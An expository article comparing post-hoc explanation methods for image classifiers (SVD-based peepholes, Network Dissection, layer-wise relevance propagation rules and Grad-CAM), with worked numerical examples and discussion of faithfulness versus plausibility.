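# Comparing local, global and SVD-based explanations of neural networks: where each falls short

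## What do these methods explain, and what makes an explanation good?

A neural network classifies an image by applying a long series of multiplications and additions to its pixels. The numbers it multiplies by come from training on example images, not from a person's choices. Anyone with a copy of the network can print those numbers, but a doctor or an engineer can't tell from them why the network labelled one picture "dog" and the next "wolf". The reasons matter because a network can be right for bad ones. Buhrmester, Münch and Arens (2019), in *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, recall a dog-or-wolf classifier that was found to be detecting snow, because of the backgrounds in its training pictures.

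Explanation methods take a trained network and produce something a person can use, such as a heatmap over an input image, a word labelling part of the network, or a short list of features. Researchers call these methods post-hoc because they leave the network unchanged.

### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as an array of numbers and passes through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b (the biases), and applies a simple function f to each resulting number. The outputs, f(Wx + b), are the layer's activations. A common choice for f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like ReLU, the whole stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. With ReLU, a weight can matter for one image but have no effect on another for which the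 unit it feeds is at zero.

Most layers in an image classifier are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters of weights at every position in the image. A layer has many filters, each with its own channel. A filter's activations form a feature map, a coarse picture of where the filter responded. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the highest score is the prediction. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and uses about 10 billion arithmetic operations per image, organised into about 100 layers of 64 to 2,048 channels.

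The same arithmetic is short enough to write out for a small network with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases. Its weight matrix W has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), its hidden layer computes ReLU(Wx), and its output is the first hidden activation minus the second. For the input x = (2, −1), the first hidden unit gets 3·2 + 0·(−1) = 6 and the second gets 4·2 + 5·(−1) = 3. Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither, and the output is 6 − 3 = 3.

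Four kinds of method start from a trained network of this sort, and they differ in what they take in and give out.

- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM take one image and one class score, and return a heatmap of the parts of the image that contributed to the score.
- Network Dissection takes the network together with a collection of images in which people have marked the concepts, and returns a label, such as "lamp", for individual units.
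- Autoencoder-based methods take a layer's activations over many images. They train a second network to encode the activations and rebuild them from the code, and return the features that the code uses.
- SVD-based methods take a matrix, either of weights or of activations, and return a list of directions in order of strength. One of them, the peephole method, goes on to produce a set of class probabilities for each image at each layer it examines.

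### The argument for SVD

In the master's thesis *Explaining Image Classification by Monitoring Layers activity*, Barrancos (2025) applies the peephole method to MobileNetV2, a compact classifier, and argues for the method by ruling out the alternatives. LRP and Grad-CAM explain specific decisions but "miss the broader network dynamics". Network Dissection gives structural insight but "may disconnect from the data". Autoencoder-based methods need another neural network, which makes them less transparent. The SVD peephole is supposed to avoid all three problems because it gets structure from the weights and data from each image's activations, and it needs no second network.

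The objection to autoencoders has the most support. Barrancos asks whether a model used to explain another model doesn't need explaining too. Manovi (2026), in *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing*, a doctoral thesis from the Bologna group behind the method, says an explanation cannot credibly rest on tools less interpretable than the model under study. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, use peepholes to diagnose faults in a satellite's reaction wheels. They decided against adding a neural classifier because it would "reintroduce an opaque classification module" and might need too much computing power for a satellite.

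The complaint is older than the peephole method and has been made about other methods too. Buhrmester and colleagues objected in 2019 that explainers which highlight image regions or keywords "are in turn black boxes". Barrancos's own list of methods that depend on an extra model includes much more than autoencoders. One method on it splits activations into non-negative parts, and another combines clustering with principal component analysis. Both are close relatives of SVD, with a model fitted on top to approximate the network's outputs. So "explaining a network with a network" accurately describes only some of the methods on the list.

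The charge that Network Dissection is disconnected from data needs clarifying before anyone can test it, because the method does use data. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a collection called Broden from five labelled image sets, ran its images through each network, and compared every unit's feature map with the labels people had put on the pixels. "Disconnect" could still mean either of two things. The labels may be distant from the training data, since Broden is separate from ImageNet and Places, the sets on which the networks were trained. Or the explanation may be distant from the individual input, since each unit gets one permanent label, which doesn't explain the particular image a user is looking at.

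Both readings are partly right. Bau and colleagues write that the method "works only as well as the underlying data set", since a unit that responds to something missing from Broden will score badly even if its meaning is clear. Manovi puts the objection more sharply, roughly as a dependence on outside concept sets and annotations. The peephole method does differ in both respects, because it finds its clusters in the network's training samples and returns a separate result for every image. But it still needs labels, because it relies on examples of known class to turn clusters into class probabilities.

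The three criticisms concern how much an explanation covers, what data it draws on and how transparent its method is. None of them concerns whether a heatmap or a unit label correctly describes what the network computes.

### Faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process and plausible if it convinces people. They show that a plausible explanation can be entirely unfaithful. For example, a tool could draw heatmaps over text that highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the heatmaps with content words more convincing, so they would trust the model more often when it is right and get better results, even though none of the heatmaps reflects the model's reasoning.

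Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases like a judge who reads a risk prediction about a defendant and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In such cases, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

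They also reject the idea that an explanation is either faithful or not. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will deviate from what the model does on some inputs. Because every method will have counterexamples, it is more useful to know how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. This applies even to methods reputed to be interpretable by design. Many researchers read the attention weights of language models as explanations until later experiments cast doubt on them. The same must hold for SVD, because its well-established mathematics is not evidence that its output matches the network's reasoning.

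Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no record of a model's true reasoning to compare an explanation against. Researchers use indirect tests instead. One such test is to erase the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and see whether the prediction changes, which assumes that the parts contribute independently of each other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that the conclusions from such tests can vary across tasks and models, and therefore treats faithfulness as an open validation problem.

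*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires, at a minimum, that any stand-in check be able to refute the explanation. Barrancos's evidence for the peephole does not clearly meet this requirement. The evaluation relies heavily on inspecting individual plots, which Barrancos calls "inherently subjective", and the thesis describes the results as possible interpretations. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, such inspection measures plausibility.

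### Scope

An explanation's scope is the range of inputs, layers and behaviours it covers. Buhrmester and colleagues call an explanation local if it accounts for a single prediction, and global if it lets a person follow the logic of the whole system from the input to every possible outcome. None of the four kinds of method meets this strict definition of global. A list of unit labels, for instance, does not show how the units combine into a class score. In the looser and more common sense, a global explanation describes what a network, or a part of it, does across many inputs.

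Gilpin and colleagues make a distinction that fits these methods better, between explanations of processing and explanations of representation. The first kind explains why a given input leads to a given output, and they compare it to a computer program's execution trace. The second describes the information the network contains, which they compare to the program's data structures. LRP and Grad-CAM explain processing, while Network Dissection explains representation. Heatmaps do miss the wider network, but this criticism is somewhat misplaced unless someone uses a handful of them to support a claim about the whole network. Manovi places the peephole between the two kinds, as a description of one image at a time that is meant to reveal the network's organisation once there are enough of them.

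An explanation with wide scope is not necessarily faithful. Network Dissection can label units throughout a network, but *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that a label does not show whether the unit plays that role in the prediction. For example, a unit could match lamps well but have no effect on the score for "bedroom". Conversely, a heatmap could be entirely faithful for one photograph but be no guide to the next.

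Gilpin and colleagues observe that revealing every operation and parameter describes a network completely. For ResNet, that description would include 50 million parameters and 10 billion operations per image, too many for anyone to learn anything from reading it.

### Transparency, and what SVD returns

The full printout lacks what is usually called transparency, a word that covers several properties. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three properties, and criticizes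 the literature for often treating interpretability as a single one. Lipton was describing predictive models, but the distinctions apply just as well to methods that explain those models, and SVD is a good test case.

Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into simple pieces, each of which takes one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. For any matrix W it gives

W = U S Vᵀ

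where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. The columns of V are input directions of length one, all perpendicular to each other; the columns of U are output directions of the same kind. S has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values, from largest to smallest and never negative. Multiplying the first column of V by W gives the first column of U, stretched by the first singular value, and so on down the list.

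For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) has two pieces. The stronger piece maps the direction (0, 1) to the direction (1, 0) and scales it by the singular value 2. The other maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) with singular value 1. Keeping only the k strongest pieces of a matrix gives its closest rank-k approximation, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the singular values left out.

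This is easy to check by multiplying U, S and Vᵀ to recover W and confirming that the columns of U and V are perpendicular. SVD is about as algorithmically transparent as a method can be. But the guarantee covers one matrix, and a network has many matrices with nonlinear functions between them. Manovi concedes that the dominant singular directions need not be the features that matter most to the network as a whole. So even if the procedure is fully transparent, the faithfulness of the explanation still has to be shown.

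SVD falls short most on decomposability. A singular vector is a list of numbers, and SVD does not label what the vector represents. In the widest layers of ResNet, a direction across the channels has 2,048 of these numbers.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise scenes. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so no information is lost and the network's predictions stay the same. But the number of distinct concepts that Network Dissection could match to a unit fell by 80%. Singular vectors are not random directions, so this does not prove that they fail to match concepts people can name. It does show that directions can be perpendicular and computed exactly without having a recognisable meaning.

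The names for singular vectors have to come from outside the factorisation. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022), which factorises the weights of a classifier called VGG-16, pairs singular vectors with computer-generated images and example photographs, which a person then has to interpret. The peephole method uses clustering to get names from class labels. Barrancos writes that every step of the peephole pipeline is "transparent, interpretable, and grounded in geometric principles". "Transparent" and "grounded in geometric principles" describe the factorisation well, but "interpretable" depends on the labels that come afterwards. An autoencoder, by contrast, could in principle have weights that nobody can follow but features that a person can name immediately.

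## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide a prediction among pixels, and does the division reflect the network?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score a network gave one class among the pixels. If the score for "dog" is 3, every pixel gets a positive or negative share of that 3, called its relevance. A heatmap shows these shares, typically with red for pixels that raised the score and blue for pixels that lowered it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for both neural networks and an older family of image classifiers.

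Barrancos criticized LRP for explaining one decision at a time. LRP is designed to do that, and whether it explains the decision correctly matters more. Adding up the pixels' shares shows whether they total the score, much as multiplying an SVD's factors shows whether they reproduce the original matrix. But a score of 3 can be divided in infinitely many ways, so a correct total is weak evidence that the division matches what the network did.

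### Working backward from the score

LRP starts with an ordinary forward pass, which computes every activation in the network. It then gives the chosen class relevance equal to its score and gives every other class none. From there it works backward one layer at a time to the pixels, splitting each unit's relevance among the units that fed it. Each of those units adds up the portions it gets from the layer above.

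The split depends on what happened in the forward pass. Unit i, with activation aᵢ, sent unit k the amount zᵢₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ, where wᵢₖ is the weight between them. Under the basic rule, unit i gets back the same fraction of k's relevance as it supplied of k's input:

Rᵢ = Σₖ (zᵢₖ / Σₕ zₕₖ) Rₖ

The index h runs over all the units that feed k. The fractions for each k add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance as the layer above it. Bach and colleagues call this a conservation law. The law holds only approximately in a network with biases, because k's bias is part of its input and receives a share of the relevance that never reaches a pixel. The activation function is missing from the formula because relevance passes through it unchanged, a convention that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the identity rule.

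In the small network from the previous section, the inputs were x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, the hidden units came to 6 and 3, and the output was 6 − 3 = 3. The output's relevance is therefore 3. The hidden units contributed 6 and −3 to the output, so they get 6/3 and −3/3 of its relevance, which is 6 and −3.

The first hidden unit received 6 from x₁ and nothing from x₂, so all of its relevance, 6, goes to x₁. The second received 8 from x₁ and −5 from x₂, for a total of 3. It has relevance −3 to pass on, so x₁ gets 8/3 of −3, or −8, and x₂ gets −5/3 of −3, or 5. In total, x₁ has 6 − 8 = −2 and x₂ has 5. These add up to 3, the total relevance of the two hidden units.

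By this division, x₂ produced the score and x₁ reduced it. Such signs can be informative. Bach and colleagues applied the basic rule to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and computed two heatmaps for an image of a 2, one for the class "2" and one for the class "6". The lower part of the digit had strongly positive relevance in both. But for "6", the upper arc had enough negative relevance to make the whole score negative, which makes sense because a 6 has no arc there.

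### Other ways to divide the same score

Under the basic rule, the shares become very large when a unit's inputs nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. Several variants control this by changing the fraction of Rₖ that goes to unit i. In the formulas below, zₖ is the total input to k, z⁺ is a contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z⁻ is a contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise.

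- The epsilon rule uses zᵢₖ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ)), where ε is a positive number. It keeps the denominator away from zero, but some relevance disappears at every layer, and with a very large ε nearly all of it does.
- The gamma rule uses (zᵢₖ + γzᵢₖ⁺) / Σₕ(zₕₖ + γzₕₖ⁺). It gives positive contributions extra weight, and a larger γ gives them more.
- The alpha-beta rule uses α·zᵢₖ⁺/Σₕzₕₖ⁺ − β·zᵢₖ⁻/Σₕzₕₖ⁻, with α − β = 1. It shares out positive and negative contributions separately. (The 2015 paper puts a plus sign in the middle and has α + β = 1, which comes to the same thing with a negative β.)
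- The z-plus rule is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. Only positive contributions count.

On the small network the z-plus calculation is very short. Only the first hidden unit contributed positively to the output, so it gets all 3. Its only positive input came from x₁, so x₁ gets all 3 and x₂ gets nothing. The other rules fall in between or lose part of the total:

| Rule | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Total |
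|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | −0.64 | 2.81 | 2.17 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.55 | 0.45 | 3 |
| Z-plus | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Every row has the same network, input and output, yet x₁ receives negative relevance under the basic rule and all of the relevance under z-plus. A user can get almost any value in between by adjusting γ. Four of the five rows conserve the total exactly, so we can't use conservation to choose among those four.

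Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms could satisfy, and they point out that satisfying them does not guarantee a meaningful result. Their counterexample divides a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, even for inputs that counted against the prediction.

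Removing inputs one at a time doesn't settle which division is right. Setting x₂ to 0 takes the small network's output from 3 to −2, a drop of 5, which matches the basic rule's figure. Setting x₁ to 0 takes the output from 3 to 0, a drop of 3, which matches the z-plus figure. The two drops add up to 8, so no division of a score of 3 could match both.

In practice, researchers use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* explains classifiers of tissue images with the epsilon rule in the final fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. For VGG-16, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, use the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, with γ falling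 from 1 to 0.01 from layer to layer. They use a separate rule for the pixels that accounts for the minimum and maximum pixel values.

LRP's basic rule keeps the negative relevance that separates one class from another, but over many layers it produces noisy maps. Rules that favour positive contributions produce smooth maps, but a later proof showed that they can lose the information about which class is being explained. As a compromise, researchers use the basic rule near the output and the positive-favouring rules in lower layers. They choose where to switch based on their experience with heatmaps, not on the network. Each step of LRP is easy to inspect, but the finished heatmap doesn't show these choices.

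### Is the basic rule just the gradient?

The gradient of a score is the rate at which the score changes with each input. Gradient times input, a simple attribution method, multiplies each rate by the input's value. When both hidden units are active, the small network computes 3x₁ − (4x₁ + 5x₂), or −x₁ − 5x₂. Its gradient is therefore (−1, −5), and multiplying by the inputs (2, −1) gives (−2, 5), the same values the basic rule gives.

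*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves that, apart from the effect of ε, LRP's epsilon rule matches gradient times input in networks with piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU. More generally, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the epsilon rule amounts to gradient times input with the derivative of each activation function f in the chain rule replaced by the ratio f(z)/z. For ReLU, the derivative and the ratio are both 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the methods coincide.

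For other activation functions, the ratio of output to input can differ greatly from the derivative. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that was once common, outputs about 0.5 when its input is close to zero. At z = 0.01, the ratio is about 50 and the derivative is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful attributions with sigmoids, and they suspect this ratio is the cause. GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that many transformers use, outputs zero when its input is zero, and its ratio stays between 0 and 1.

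For ReLU networks, then, one line of code in standard software can produce the same heatmap as the basic rule. The heatmap also has the gradient's faults. Binder, Weber and colleagues note that gradients in ReLU networks have statistics that resemble noise.

The equivalence does give the relevance scores an exact meaning, which few explanation methods provide. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input plus a constant, and the basic rule assigns each pixel its own term in that function.

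The trouble is how much the statement takes for granted. Han, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Respect the Model*, recorded which ReLUs were on and which positions max-pooling selected while a network classified an image. They then gave the network an empty image and forced it to repeat the recorded choices. VGG-16 still got 57.5% of ImageNet's validation images right, compared with 69.8% normally, and ResNet-50 got 56.9% instead of 74.4%. So the pattern of active and inactive units carries much of the information about the class. LRP treats that pattern as given, and a unit at zero gets no relevance under the basic rule. (Han and colleagues were promoting a method of their own, one that does count contributions to inactive units. The accuracy figures don't depend on it.)

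Defenders of LRP can also reply that the equivalence covers only the basic rule and its epsilon variant. When Binder, Weber and colleagues blurred patches of images to see which affected the prediction, several LRP variants did substantially better than gradient times input. This is a fair defence of LRP as people use it, but those variants lack the exact interpretation that the basic and epsilon rules have, so they need their own justification.

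### Positive-only rules and the loss of the class

The z-plus rule produces some of LRP's clearest heatmaps. But *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proved that in a deep enough network, these heatmaps stop depending on the later layers, which decide the class.

The proof treats each backward step as multiplication by a matrix whose entries are the fractions in the rule. Under z-plus, none of these fractions is negative. Suppose every layer has two units, A and B. A passes 70% of its relevance to A in the layer below and 30% to B, while B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. If all the relevance starts at A, the split one layer down is 70 to 30, and if it all starts at B, the split is 40 to 60. After two layers, the splits are 61 to 39 and 52 to 48. After three, they are roughly 58 to 42 and 56 to 44. Each layer mixes the relevance again, so the split soon depends very little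 on where the relevance started.

In general, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. An SVD of the product would show one singular value much larger than the others. The relevance that comes down from the output can then change only the overall scale of the heatmap, and plotting software removes that difference when it rescales heatmaps.

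The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutional layers mix relevance only between neighbouring positions, so convergence over the whole image takes longer, and filters that cover a single position produce convergence only at that position.

Real networks are deep enough for this convergence to matter. Sixt and colleagues sent two random sets of relevance backward from the final layer and measured how closely they lined up, with 1 meaning the same direction. They tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs, along with a six-layer network trained on smaller images. Every modified backward rule reached at least 0.99 except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, both of which let negative relevance interact with positive. Under z-plus, the median was within a millionth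 of 1 even in the six-layer network. In another test on VGG-16, they computed z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image. After scaling, the absolute differences between the two maps summed to 0.000371.

Gur, Ali and Wolf (2021), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, also criticize LRP in general for giving the same picture whichever class is being explained. But they too recommend a rival method, and the version of LRP they write down is the positive-only one. The digit heatmaps for "2" and "6" show that the basic rule does distinguish classes.

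Adding back some negative relevance has limited benefit. With α = 2 and β = 1, the usual setting, the alpha-beta rule still converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less strongly on VGG-16, but the maps were noisy. Mixed recipes, which use the basic rule in the fully connected layers, made VGG-16's heatmaps respond to changes in the top layers, but Sixt and colleagues found that the response mostly brightened or dimmed whole regions and did not pick out different details within them. The mixed recipe didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer.

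Critics usually point out that replacing a network's upper layers with random numbers barely changes the heatmap. Binder, Weber and colleagues, five of whom also co-wrote the original LRP paper, argue that these critics expect too much change. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layers can make the grass matter, so a faithful heatmap should leave it blank before and after the replacement. Channels with large activations are also likely to remain influential whatever layers are above them. This explains why heatmaps for a randomized network might resemble those for the intact one, but not the example of the cat and the spaniel, where the network was intact and only the class being explained had changed.

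Two papers from 2025 propose a different cause. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that positive-only rules tend to reconstruct the input. In a layer with many random weight vectors, ReLU keeps only those that point to the same side as the image vector. When these are added together, their sideways parts cancel and the sum points along the image vector. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this for random networks with one hidden layer. They conclude that such heatmaps show the input information that a network uses, rather than scoring each pixel. If they are right, this would explain why the maps have such convincing, crisp outlines of objects and why random weights don't spoil them. But it is an awkward defence of LRP, because the method was meant to score pixels.

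Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, show that the possible range of relevance under the alpha-beta rule doesn't depend on the size of the weights, unlike the range for gradients or the epsilon rule. They regard this as robustness and use it to explain why LRP reacts so little to random weights. The bound is tight for z-plus, where the range is 1 for a score scaled to 1. For β = 1 and a network of 16 layers, their formula gives a range of about 3.2 billion, which barely constrains the relevance. A method that is robust to large weights may also be insensitive to weights that matter, and the bound alone can't distinguish robustness from insensitivity.

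### The noise-cancelling microphone

In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) object to LRP on different grounds, using a model with no hidden layers. One microphone, x₁, picks up a voice and a hum, and a second, x₂, picks up only the hum. A model that outputs x₁ − x₂ recovers the voice perfectly. They call the voice the signal and the hum the distractor.

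When the voice is 1 and the hum is 3, x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3, and the output is 1. The basic rule gives x₁ a relevance of 4 and x₂ a relevance of −3, so the heatmap shows the hum at full strength in both inputs, even though the forward pass cancelled it. According to Kindermans and colleagues, the correct relevances are 1 and 0, because only the first microphone picks up the voice, and only the voice should count. They conclude that LRP gives the wrong explanation even for the simplest kind of network, and they call this a cause for concern because people use it on networks with millions of parameters.

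The z-plus rule gives 1 and 0 here only by luck. If the hum is −3 instead of 3, the inputs are −2 and −3 and the output is still 1, but z-plus assigns all the relevance to the second microphone, which carries no voice.

Whether the basic rule is wrong depends on what one wants to know. The relevances (4, −3) describe exactly what the model uses. Unplugging the second microphone raises the output from 1 to 4, which would surprise an engineer who had read that its relevance was zero. But (4, −3) is misleading as a description of where the voice is, and (1, 0) is the right answer to that question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which classifies such methods and their failures, takes the general view that a failure occurs when someone uses a method to answer a question it was not designed for, and this case fits that view well.

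An LRP heatmap can be faithful to the network and still mislead its reader. A doctor who sees a bright patch on the heatmap of a scan will probably take it to mean that the disease is there, which is a claim about the signal. If the patch is bright only because the network uses it to cancel out a scanner artefact, the doctor will be wrong about the patient.

Kindermans and colleagues also give evidence that deep networks do much of this cancelling. They compared candidate directions in the inputs to VGG-16's units by measuring how much of the information in a unit's output each direction could account for. Directions taken from the unit's weights did fairly well in the first layer, but not much better than random in the higher layers.

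Their remedy, PatternAttribution, estimates the signal direction from how the inputs and outputs vary together over many images, and uses it to correct the weights during the backward pass. This solves the microphone example. On VGG-16, the patches it ranked highest reduced the network's confidence much faster than those chosen by the basic rule. But it needs training data (half of ImageNet's, in their experiments), so its heatmaps reflect the statistics of a dataset as well as the computation for one image. It also has the rank-one problem. Sixt and colleagues couldn't prove that it must converge, but it did in their measurements, more slowly than z-plus.

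### LRP for transformers

All the rules above assume that a unit adds up separate contributions from its inputs and then applies a function to the sum. Bach and colleagues state this as a condition for using the rules. Transformers, the networks used in current language models and many image models, violate this condition in two places.

One is attention. For each token (a word, part of a word or patch of an image), an attention layer computes how much to take from every other token, and multiplies those amounts by vectors that represent the tokens. Both factors depend on the input. If they are 2 and 3, there is no obvious way to say how much of their product, 6, came from each. Gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, so the contributions add up to 12, twice the product.

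The other is normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Doubling all the activations leaves the result unchanged, so the gradient-times-input scores across the layer add up to zero, whatever the output was. Normalisation therefore loses relevance, whereas the first case adds it.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank a translation model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. It avoided the difficulty by stopping the backward pass at the heads, before it reached the input words. Ali and colleagues proposed a fuller extension of LRP in 2022, but according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations of that extension applied LRP only inside the attention blocks and skipped the fully connected blocks between them.

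In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP, which has rules for attention and normalisation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient form of it to find which inputs a forecasting model relies on. This form again multiplies the input by a modified gradient. It needs only one backward pass, with small local changes at nonlinear functions, attention and normalisation. The link that Ancona and colleagues found in 2017 therefore still holds in a way, but the gradient now has to be modified in more places.

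Attention by itself doesn't account for word order, so transformers need separate information about each token's position. That information also affects the output, so a heatmap that gives relevance only to words leaves out the contribution of position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls attribution to positions the missing ingredient in explaining transformers.

The other practical problem is that every new architecture seems to need new rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, a version of LRP meant to avoid this by attaching rules to basic operations instead of whole layers. It follows the record of operations that standard software keeps for computing gradients, and each operation passes relevance on only after receiving all the relevance from above. This would make LRP easier to apply to an unfamiliar network, but someone still has to choose the rule for each operation.

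Reports differ on how well LRP works for transformers. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan cite recent work in which the gamma rule gave highly faithful explanations of transformers and of Mamba, a newer type of network. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) covers cases where LRP's scores disagree with the effect of removing one token at a time. Such a disagreement does not by itself show which method is wrong, because the effects of removing inputs need not add up to the network's score. Even in the network with two inputs, they added up to 8 for a score of 3.

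## What does a Grad-CAM heatmap show, and when does it mislead?

LRP traces a score back to the pixels and needs a rule for every layer on the way. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops much earlier, at one convolutional layer, usually the last. It scores the positions in that layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose the last convolutional layer because its units respond to things like object parts and its feature maps still show where those parts roughly are. The later fully connected layers lose that information.

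### From gradients to a heatmap

Let Aᵏ be the feature map of channel k in the chosen layer, Aᵏᵢⱼ its activation in row i and column j, and y the score of the class in question. After an ordinary forward pass, software computes the gradient of y with respect to every activation in the layer. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all Z positions, which gives the channel a single weight:

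αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

For VGG-16, L is a 14 × 14 grid of numbers. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the grid to the size of the image by blending the values of neighbouring cells, and the plotting software rescales the grid's values to run from 0 to 1.

When Selvaraju and colleagues left out Grad-CAM's ReLU, the error rate in locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%, because negative values often mark objects of other classes. Since the ReLU removes those values, a reader who wants to see what counted against "cat" needs a second heatmap, made with the sign of the gradients reversed.

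Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks that end in a particular way. These networks average each feature map over all positions and compute the class score from the averages with a single layer. If that layer's weights for the class are wₖ, and we ignore the bias, the score is

y = Σₖ wₖ (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ (Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

The part in brackets on the right is CAM's heatmap, and its average over all positions is the score. The gradient for channel k is wₖ/Z at every position, so its average is also wₖ/Z. Grad-CAM therefore gives CAM's map divided by Z, and the rescaling removes that factor.

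ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet all end this way, so Grad-CAM at their last convolutional layer divides the score exactly among the grid cells before the ReLU discards the negative shares.

### What the averaging loses

VGG-16 feeds its last feature maps into fully connected layers instead of averaging them. These layers have a separate weight for every position, so the gradient can differ between positions.

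Suppose one channel on a 2 × 2 grid has activation 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The gradients are 2 at the top left and −1 at the other three positions. If a single linear layer without a bias computes the score, these gradients are its weights, and the score is 4·2 = 8, all of it from the top left. But Grad-CAM weights the channel by its mean gradient, (2 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.25, so the top left gets −0.25·4 = −1. The ReLU turns this into 0, which leaves the heatmap blank.

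Averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM highlight a location that contributes nothing to the score. Suppose the top left and bottom right both have activation 4, and the gradient is 2 at the top left and 0 everywhere else. The score is still 8, all of it from the top left. The mean gradient is now 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both corners the same value, 2.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace both errors to the single weight per channel. A channel can enter the heatmap only in its original pattern or with all its signs reversed, whatever the later layers do with individual positions. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

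H = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

where ⊙ means multiplication position by position. In both examples it gives 8 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. This is gradient times input from the previous section, applied to feature maps instead of pixels.

The proof for HiResCAM covers only the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in exactly one fully connected layer. In that case, the score is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a bias, and HiResCAM displays the terms of the sum. Draelos and Carin claim no such guarantee for earlier layers or for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same heatmap for networks that average their feature maps, so HiResCAM is provably better only for networks with one fully connected layer and no averaging. Draelos and Carin had to use altered versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 to get such networks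 for their experiments.

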